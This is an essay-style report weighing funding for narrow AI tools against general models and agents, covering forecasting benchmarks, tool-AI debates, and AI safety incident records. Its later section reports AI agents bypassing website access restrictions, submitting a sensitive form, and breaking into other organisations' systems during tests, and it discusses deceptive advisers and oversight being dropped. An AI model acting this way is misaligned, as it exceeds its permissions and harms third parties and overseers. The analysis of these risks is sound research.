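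Proof checkers are specialised tools that became more useful as general models improved. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes Alpöge's proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as almost unreadable. Mathematicians trust it because several proof checkers verified every step. These programs aren't AI, but they do one bounded job, and demand for them grows as general models write more proofs.

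Google DeepMind's choices also suggest that the specialised approach lost on merit. In 2024 the company gave the same Olympiad problems to a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language, and found the results promising. A year later it used a system of that kind for its gold-medal attempt. The company could afford both approaches, so a lack of money probably does not explain the change.

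### Weather forecasting

Specialised models still lead in weather forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys systems built on large language models and concludes that none matches specialised weather models at numerical forecasting. Language-model agents are more useful for related tasks, such as interpreting warnings and coordinating the response.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest specialised weather model. The model starts from two estimates of the state of the atmosphere six hours apart, along with recent satellite images, and predicts the next six hours. It then feeds much of that prediction back in as input and repeats the process until the forecast reaches 15 days. Each forecast consists of 64 versions with small random differences, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast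 is.

Forecasters score such a range of predictions with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here y is the value that occurred, and F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z. The term 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast of exactly 22 scores 2, while a forecast that gives even odds to 18 and 22 scores 1.

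Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 at weather stations they had kept out of its training data. For short-range temperature forecasts, its error score was up to 30 percent lower than that of its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, and up to 40 percent lower than that of the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), long the standard in the field. Higher in the atmosphere, it improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5 percent, enough to forecast six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasts used to gain about one day of range per decade. At that rate, a six-hour gain would have taken about two and a half years, but Google made it in a little over a year.

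These are a developer's tests of its own model, and independent results for AI forecasts are more mixed. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compares ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS, with its physics-based one at more than 9,000 stations between July and November 2025. AIFS ran ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy, but its raw wind forecasts were clearly worse at every forecast range. Its coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of 9, may partly explain this.

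A simple statistical correction removed most of the difference. For wind, it replaces the forecast's average f and variance S² with

μ = a + b²f and σ² = c² + d²S²

and chooses the four numbers a, b, c and d so that recent forecasts would have scored as well as possible. The physics-based forecasts kept a small lead, mostly at short range. ECMWF has since upgraded AIFS. In a six-week live comparison in summer 2026, Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 was about 5 percent better on wind than AIFS and the other baselines.

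*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that AI models predicted record-breaking heat better than physics-based forecasts did, although models that learn from past weather might be expected to fail on such events. GenCast, an earlier Google model, performed about as well as the kind of statistical correction that Kocsis and Baran used, so a very small specialised tool can sometimes compete with a very large one.

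### Protein structure and driving

Specialised and general systems are harder to compare on protein structure and driving, because chatbots don't normally attempt either job. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on structures that laboratories had determined by experiment and placed in a public archive. A chatbot can explain what a protein does or run AlphaFold for a researcher, but AlphaFold still predicts the structure.

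Response time matters more in driving. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so it would go another 56 metres while a model reasoned for two seconds before braking. Driving software also has to work when the car loses its data connection, which favours a system small enough to run on board. General models may eventually become fast and compact enough for this, but today they pose little threat to a service such as Waymo.

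### Small models for one business task

For routine office work, a company can pay for each use of a large general model or tune a small language model for one job. The full cost of each use is c + eL, where c is the price of running the model once, e is its error rate and L is the average loss from a mistake.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer emails. A general model costs 1 cent per email and gets 2 percent wrong. A small model costs 0.1 cents and gets 3 percent wrong, and tuning it costs $20,000. If mistakes are harmless, the small model saves 0.9 cents per email and repays its tuning cost after about 2.2 million emails. If each mistake costs 50 cents, the saving falls to 0.4 cents per email and repayment takes 5 million emails. If each mistake costs a dollar, the general model is cheaper however many emails arrive. Halving the general model's price would also make it cheaper in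 the 50-cent case, so falling prices for general models can turn a good investment in a small model into a bad one.

Tuning can make a small model better at a narrow task such as writing weather reports. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write forecast discussions in the style of the US National Weather Service. They tested it on 1,033 examples from two offices absent from its training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, raised its score for professional style from 0.318 to 0.619 and its score for sticking to the weather data from 0.881 to 0.940. The weather data came from WeatherNext 2, which is also a narrow tool.

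*WeatherSyn* (2026) compares a tuned model with general ones on a similar task. The tuned model had an average precision of 0.60 across eight aspects of the weather, while the commercial general models scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Those general models included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were already old when the paper appeared, so the newest ones might close the gap.

The evidence on forecasting is also divided. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from a numerical forecasting system either improved its accuracy or made no difference, and small models trained from scratch sometimes did better with less computing. A larger study found that language models did help. On questions about future events, where news matters more than numerical data, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger leading models and gave more reliable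 probabilities.

A company can also save money without giving up the general model. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) recommends systems in which experts lay out the steps of a task in advance and a language model carries them out. The model is given only the information it needs at each step, which lowers costs because most suppliers charge by the amount of text processed.

A buyer with many different tasks gains little by switching between general models instead of using one good one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that different models led on different tasks. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0 percent on one test of software repair, compared with 64.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on several other tests. Yet across 14 benchmarks, Sol averaged 97.6 percent of the best score on each. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best for every task cost only 5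 percent less than always choosing the best.

General systems can now build specialised ones. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested coding agents on an industrial maintenance task, predicting a machine's condition from its sensor readings. Each agent had two hours to build a predictor using data from one group of machines, and the researchers then tested the predictor on machines the agent had never seen. They used 24 public datasets. On four of these, they also implemented 20 published specialist methods in 30 versions, and only 6 versions beat the strongest agent's design.

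The finished predictor in that experiment is still a narrow tool, and the factory that runs it may never need the general agent again. But the agent replaces much of the specialist's development work. Funding for specialist developers could therefore shrink while the number of specialised tools grows, because each tool costs less to build.

### What the bitter lesson covers

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known argument against specialisation in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that each time general methods that could use more computing power eventually outperformed them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) applies this argument to business software. It concludes that tools and guardrails made for one field still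 matter, but that they fix failures one at a time and "history suggests that general methods eventually win".

Sutton's argument is about methods, though, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaProof learned with the same algorithm that had mastered chess and Go. WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor partly through a larger network and 20 more years of historical data. Both fit the bitter lesson, even though each does only one job. In weather forecasting, models based on physics equations that scientists wrote by hand lost ground. The success of specialised weather models is therefore evidence against the idea that general systems always win, but not against Sutton's argument.

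Whether broad training helps seems to depend mostly on the data. It can help with mathematics because textbooks, papers and computer code contain a great deal of it, and an idea from one branch can solve a problem in another. Weather data is a huge grid of changing measurements, and training on more text does little to improve a humidity forecast. Language models also tend to break numbers into fragments of text, one of the weaknesses that Xu and colleagues list. When general and specialised systems are about equally accurate, the choice between them can depend on speed and volume, as it does in driving and email sorting.

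When errors have serious consequences, buyers will pay more for the more accurate system, whether it is specialised or general. In medical imaging, which system is more accurate may depend on the disease. A general model can learn from the many publicly available scans of common conditions, but images of rare diseases are often held privately in hospital archives. Specialised scan readers would then keep their lead longest on rare diseases, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal but there are few patients to pay for the software.

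### Who paid for the leading specialised systems

Companies that also build general models paid for many of the best specialised systems. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaFold, and developed WeatherNext 3 with Google Research. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, although it also raises money from outside investors. Kocsis and Baran trace most of the AI weather models that first rivalled physics-based forecasts to large technology companies, including Google, Huawei and NVIDIA.

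This makes it hard to argue that the market neglects narrow tools as a class. It also fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory. Venture capital figures don't include much of this money.

Public money contributed too. ECMWF, which European governments support, developed AIFS and the historical weather archive that the models from Google, Huawei and NVIDIA were trained on. WeatherNext 3 still starts each forecast with an estimate of the atmosphere from ECMWF's physics-based system. AlphaFold similarly relied on decades of laboratory work that its developer did not pay for. In these fields, as with small languages, companies may be less likely to fund the data than the model.

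The famous specialised systems are also a biased sample. Weather, proteins and driving offer large markets or scientific prestige, so rich companies chose to work on them. A tool that no large company wanted to build has no benchmark score to compare with a general model's. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence about software for a rare disease or a language with 50,000 speakers.

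## The argument for building tools instead of general agents

A narrow tool that performs slightly worse than a general model could still deserve the next dollar of funding if general systems put third parties in enough danger. That danger is the main reason people give for building AI that assists people instead of AI that acts for them. Much of the debate is about autonomy rather than generality, though, and some of the best-known proposals would allow a very general system as long as it only gave advice.

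### An adviser that does not act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design a superhuman AI agent with goals friendly to people. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the argument, credits him with the term "tool AI". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes his main example, Google Maps. The program scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't depend on the driver obeying, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

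In his account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. Given a fixed set of data D, both find the action A that scores highest on some measure P:

A* = arg max P(A, D)

An agent then carries out A*, while a tool explains A* to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can replace "execute" with "explain". Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this separation, and that AI as capable as people probably would too.

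He also answered several objections. He argued that a tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person, and that a tool that helps to improve itself can stop after a set number of rounds. Another objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such a person would also ignore theories of friendly AI, so the remedy was security against reckless builders. This is a large concession, because safety then depends on stopping other people from building agents, which a better tool can't do by itself.

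Although Google Maps is a narrow tool, Karnofsky was arguing for an adviser with general intelligence rather than for narrow tools. He wanted it to be useful enough to help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year that such an adviser would be hard to specify safely. Google Maps can score routes with a simple, well-understood search, but harder problems have too many options for that. Mathematicians and computer scientists needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube and to write a program that finds such solutions. An adviser that outdid people on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs, and its designers would have much more trouble predicting what it might try.

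Explaining the advice is also difficult. Suppose the adviser recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Biologists can't confirm this by reading the sequence. If the designers require explanations that users can understand, the program needs a way to choose among possible explanations. If it chooses whichever explanation leads to the outcome users rate highest, it can choose a false explanation that persuades them to act over a true one. Yudkowsky's general point was that designers have to translate "just make suggestions" into mathematics, and the danger lies in that mathematics.

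Some of these checks have become easier since 2012. A biologist could now use AlphaFold to get a second prediction of the protein's shape, but not to find out whether the protein cures anything. The objection is also much weaker for bounded tasks. A route planner is judged roughly by travel time, which a driver can check with a watch, and a caption can be compared with the recording. Yudkowsky's reply therefore weakens the case for Karnofsky's general adviser more than the case for narrow tools.

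*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a general adviser could fail. The best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource efficiently, and one of those resources is the AI itself. If a factory owner asks for the cheapest way to run the plant, the correct answer may be to put the adviser in charge. A captioning program can't give that answer because it doesn't produce plans.

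### Why competition may turn tools into agents

Even if developers could build a safe adviser, customers might not want it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools in the market because they do more of the work and learn better.

The economic half of the argument starts with Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If AI handles a share a of the working time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

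1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a/k]

Suppose a programming job takes ten hours, with nine spent writing code and one spent on human checking. If AI makes the writing nine times faster, the job takes two hours, and checking is half of it. If the writing becomes instantaneous, checking is the whole job and still takes an hour. A company therefore gains more from removing the human checker as the AI gets better.

Human checking can also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

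A company should keep a human check if its cost, h, is less than r·L, where r is how much the check reduces the chance of an accident and L is the loss from an accident. Suppose a $50 check prevents a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss. It saves $100 on average, so it is worth doing. But if 60 percent of the loss would fall on outsiders, the company saves only $40 and has a reason to drop the check. Competition leads companies to drop too much oversight when part of the damage is an externality, even if every company understands the risks perfectly.

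Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose engineers want to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. Testing random temperatures might take about a thousand attempts. A system that picks each temperature can test the midpoint of the remaining range, discard half and repeat, which takes only ten tests. Gwern notes that AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from a fixed set of games, and surpassed people only after playing against itself. Similarly, a record of random arm movements might not contain a single successful grip for a robot to learn from.

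Gwern finds the same advantage in how neural networks compute and learn. They do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. He also argues that an agent that has learned when acting doesn't help can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose not to act.

Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly. By his definition, a speech model takes an action whenever it gives one moment of audio more weight than another. AlphaProof chose its next steps and learned from the results, but it produced only proofs. Developers can therefore get many of the benefits he describes without letting a system send messages, spend money or control machines. The logical argument also compares only performance, and an agent that matches a tool on every task may still do more damage when it fails.

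The learning half is also open to question, because general language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, the engineer Eric Drexler takes this to show that AI can learn a great deal "without striving and acting". Gwern draws a different lesson, because GPT-3 could imitate agents well even though it was trained only to predict text. A developer who avoids training an agent might still end up with a model that others can easily turn into one.

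The products of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the economic half. According to Aguirre, large AI companies informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that laboratories build agents because their users want them. It adds that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent, so developers may get agent-like behaviour even if they don't want it.

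Programming has changed the most. *45 Thoughts About Agents* is by a programmer who can now work productively with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without looking at the code, and who thinks this was not possible before Anthropic released the Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. In the ten-hour example, not having to look at the code removes much of the remaining hour.

Programming suits agents unusually well because automatic tests catch many errors, a developer can usually undo a bad change, and the customer wants working software rather than advice about it. In weather forecasting, by contrast, the forecast is the finished product, and the model would not become more accurate if it could also cancel flights. The same is true of captions and protein structures, and the leading systems in those fields still only supply information. Gwern's prediction has held up best where customers were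 paying for advice only because software couldn't yet do the job itself.

Agents also create demand for tools. A coding agent calls compilers and test programs, and a research agent can run AlphaFold. As agents spread, fewer people may use narrow tools directly, but the tools may run more often.

### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, a model for getting general abilities without a general agent. Developers would build many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do any task that people wanted done.

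Drexler argues that buyers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job needs every possible ability. An agent that could do everything would need the equivalent of all the services that do these jobs, plus a way to coordinate them, so combining them in one opaque system would hide the complexity without removing it. If the services stay separate, engineers can test each one, limit the information it receives and restore an earlier version. They can also have independently built systems check one another's proposals for flaws.

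An AI system may need broad knowledge even for a bounded task. A good machine translator of engineering manuals needs a lot of engineering knowledge, but it only translates. Drexler's limits apply to what a service does, whereas investors who fund narrow AI usually look for a separate product or model.

Ngo (2019) accepted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that AI services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. Ngo doubted that the services would stay both safe and competitive, because very powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and weaker ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. For example, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas while writing the critique, and it is unclear how one service would pass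 such an impression to another. If many services need the same abilities, one system with all of them may also be cheaper.

Another worry is the system that coordinates the tools. A company might use separate services to study its market, plan products and order supplies. Deciding when to use each one requires broad knowledge and plans that may run for months. If the company tells the coordinator to maximise shareholder value, the combined system starts to resemble an agent with an open-ended goal. Ngo expects the company to stop needing a chief executive once the chief executive can no longer improve on the system's advice. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

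Limiting each service may not limit the combined system. If the ordering service may spend no more than $1,000 at a time, a coordinator that places 500 orders can still spend $500,000. The company also needs a limit on total spending and, more generally, has to test the services together. Drexler wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

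Drexler had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but his 2023 review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, acknowledges that AI developed differently. A single language model can translate, summarise and write code, and developers adapt it to particular jobs with further training or written instructions. He still knew of no persuasive argument for powerful unitary agents, but he thought people would probably develop them.

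This change makes Drexler's proposal a weaker argument for funding narrow models. A hospital could follow much of his advice by renting a general model, giving it one job and blocking its access to anything else. The money would go to the lab that developed the general model and to whoever built and tested the restrictions. His argument supports investment in bounded products, but it no longer gives much reason to train a separate model for each.

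### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre's 2025 essay judges AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence (which other frameworks call capability) instead of dividing them into tools and agents. The essay considers systems that rate high on all three the most dangerous. Aguirre reasons that people are so effective because they have all three properties, and that a machine with all three could replace them completely. Beyond the human level, such a machine could outperform whole companies or governments, and its developers could not reliably control it because they could neither understand nor predict it.

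*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. An auction-bidding program acts on its own but only bids. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very well. AlphaGo is brilliant at a single game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. Aguirre thinks tools can do harm too, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

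A system belongs to the most dangerous group only if it has all three properties, so reducing any one of them takes it out. A self-driving car is outside the group because it only drives, and a brilliant general adviser is outside it because people decide what to do with its answers. Aguirre accepts both, and his definition of Tool AI includes general-purpose models of about human ability if people can be sure of controlling them. Funding narrow tools is therefore only one way to keep systems out of the most dangerous group.

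Control has to come with a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already work this way in fields where failures can kill people. The strongest reason to believe the stated probability would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will extend them to much larger programs.

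Even with AI's help, a proof checker can only confirm a statement written in exact terms. "A person can switch this off" is hard to define for software that may have copied itself to other computers. Narrow tools have an advantage because a proof about a program that only returns text has far fewer possible effects to cover.

Aguirre also wants to connect several tools into larger systems that people can monitor. No component would come close to AGI, but the whole system would be highly general and capable. Ngo's doubt about Drexler's coordinator applies here too. The three-part test has to be applied to the finished system, which could fail even if every component were safe, if the people monitoring it gradually stopped checking.

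The case for waiting is that most people would still get AGI's benefits if society delayed it until it was safe, whereas building it too early could cause a permanent loss. Aguirre admits that slower medical progress is a real drawback of delay. The argument works only if waiting is possible, and more money for tools would not stop a rival from building AGI. The essay therefore also calls for limits on computing power, international agreements and stricter liability for the most dangerous systems.

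Aguirre has since widened the argument in an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). The institute, which he heads, describes the series as a warning about races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He recommends purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, supported by restrictions on access and safeguards outside the AI. The concern about attachment shows that having one purpose is not enough to make a tool low-risk. For example, a companion app's only purpose may be to keep lonely people talking, which could itself be harmful.

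### Specialised tools or a general scientist

In *Silicon Valley Is Investing in the Wrong A.I.*, a New York Times essay from October 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasted unreliable general chatbots with specialised successes such as AlphaFold and Waymo's cars. He argued that laboratories should put more of their resources into specialised tools for fields such as science, medicine and education.

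Those examples show how good specialised AI can be, but they are weak evidence that investors neglect it, since Google's parent company paid for much of both. General models have improved since the essay appeared and have now solved famous research problems in mathematics. Marcus's argument is strongest in fields where errors have serious consequences and general models still make too many of them. If general models become reliable in those fields, the argument will have to depend on safety or cost instead.

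Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, favors building AI that is general but not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would be designed to understand the world and would have no goals of its own.

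Scientist AI could speed up research and supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low. If every permitted action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm and agents took a million actions a day, they would cause about one such harm a day on average.

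This design answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because an honest probability doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer or acts on it. Developers would still have to confirm that training had not produced hidden goals. Somebody could also write a simple program that repeatedly queried Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carried it out. That program would be an agent, and a far more capable one than the same program built around a captioner.

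### Control through deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on the kind of AI that developers build. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They think people can keep control of capable AI through the way they deploy it, by giving a system only the permissions it needs, monitoring and auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

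Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why safety can't depend on the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email may have no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider can see who sent the message and where its links lead, so it is often better placed to stop the fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Gwern about competition. They expect many businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with bad safety records fell behind. The r·L calculation suggests that both sides can be right. A car company pays heavily for its crashes through lawsuits, lost permits and lost customers, so it has good reason to keep its safety checks. A company whose agent helps to spread a cyberattack may pay for little of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism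 is better justified where the law or the market makes the company that caused the harm pay for it.

If they are right, a system's permissions affect its risk more than its model does. A narrow program with unlimited access to a bank's payment system could do more harm than a general model that can only draft letters.

### Which arguments support funding narrow tools

Only arguments against generality give a direct reason to fund narrow tools. The table separates them from arguments against autonomy.

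| Proposal | What it would limit | What it would still allow | Direct support for narrow tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Autonomy | A general adviser | No |
| Drexler's services | The task each service performs | General models adapted to bounded jobs | Partial |
| Aguirre's three-part test | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | General advisers and narrow agents | Partial |
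| Marcus's specialised systems | Generality | Narrow agents, such as self-driving cars | Yes |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Autonomy and goals | General scientific knowledge | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's controls | Permissions and uses | Either kind of system | No |

An investor who agreed with Karnofsky or Bengio could fund only a general adviser and no narrow tools such as captioning software. An investor worried only about autonomy might even prefer that adviser to a self-driving car, which is narrow but acts without human approval.

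The best safety argument for narrow tools is that people can more easily specify and test a bounded task and predict how the tool will perform it. This argument does not require the tool to be passive. Gwern's competition argument is also weaker against narrowness than against passivity, because a narrow trading program can become fully autonomous and remain narrow. A general model may still replace a narrow tool by doing the same job better or more cheaply, though this varies by field.

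Promoting tools could also backfire. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that plan well, though largely harmless as tools, could make agents much more powerful as soon as someone connects the two. It even considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available tools are still weak. This is a serious objection to subsidising general advisers, and it also applies to narrow software that designs viruses or finds security flaws. It hardly applies to a captioning program, which would add little to a future agent's abilities.

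## Safety records, and whether more tools would lower the risk

Accident and misuse records, though patchy, offer a test of the claim that bounded tasks are easier to specify, check and predict than open-ended ones. The records for general systems are mostly incidents that developers found and chose to disclose, while those for narrow tools include measured error rates, some of them very high.

### What has gone wrong with general systems

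Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, such as working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form it should not have submitted. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

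Four earlier incidents were more serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions a worse case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided anything as severe partly through luck.

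None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so estimates of catastrophic risk rest on judgements about what the models could do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, assessed one such estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training.

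That reassurance will weaken as models improve. It also comes from a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

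Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that such reviews rely heavily on judgement because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

### Narrow tools that failed or could do harm

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the program flagged 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

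In a hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a program with those figures would catch 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 170 patients who did not have it.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. With the new version set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false.

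These figures do not measure how many patients were harmed. Doctors can recognise sepsis without the software, so a missed alert is dangerous mainly when staff rely on the software. False alerts can also cause harm if nurses learn to ignore alerts.

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in an investigation for The Markup, compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. Such inaccurate forecasts mostly waste officers' time, but the software can also direct police unfairly. Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a forecasting program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that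 both groups used drugs at similar rates. Patrols sent to the targeted areas would record more crime there, which would influence the next forecast.

Drug-design software is dangerous for a different reason, because people can also use it to find poisons. Urbina and colleagues (2022) worked at a company that used AI to find promising medicines and avoid toxic ones. When they had the same kind of software look for toxic molecules instead, in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would be a separate obstacle, so the demonstration is evidence of a hazard, not of actual harm. Still, the software was not low-risk, even though it was narrow by any definition.

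### Why incident counts are not rates

The number of reported incidents depends on the number of times people use a system (U), the share of uses that go wrong (r), and the share of failures that people detect and report (d). The expected count is U·r·d, so a count alone does not determine r.

Suppose people use a general model a billion times and report 100 incidents, and use a narrow tool a million times and report 10. The general model has ten times as many reported incidents but a hundredth of the reported rate per use. If users report half of the narrow tool's failures but only one in 200 of the general model's, both actually fail at the same rate, once per 50,000 uses.

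Anthropic's search for break-ins is a rare case with published usage figures, but the incident rate still depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

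| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Everything scanned | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest. None of the rates applies to customers, because the incidents happened in hacking tests that Anthropic ran without the safeguards in its released models.

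Past rates are even less useful for predicting catastrophes. General chatbots have been popular for about four years without causing one. But even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 53 percent every year, there would have been a 5 percent chance of getting through all four years without one, so the record alone rules out very little. The systems have also changed so much that the first of those years is poor evidence about the coming year. Narrow tools have caused no catastrophe either, but the better reason for confidence in most of them is that nobody can describe how a captioning tool or a sepsis score, for example, would cause one.

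### Are bounded tasks easier to assure?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), which concerns policing, makes the most detailed recent argument for the safety of narrow tools. Like Wang and colleagues, Relins and Birks start from the labelled examples that let developers measure a narrow system's errors. They argue that this work makes other safety questions answerable too. Evaluators can compare error rates across ethnic groups or ages, and they can vary one input at a time to see which ones affect the result. Because the output is a score or a match, it is clear what the police officer still has to decide.

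A police force can start using a general model by writing a prompt, without collecting any examples or measuring any errors. If the model summarises a witness statement, every sentence may be true while an important detail is missing. An officer can find that out only by reading the whole statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that safety work becomes "an optional, external add-on". They cite a test of general models on programming tasks, which were chosen because a computer could check the answers. Code that passed the checks was often still unfit for use.

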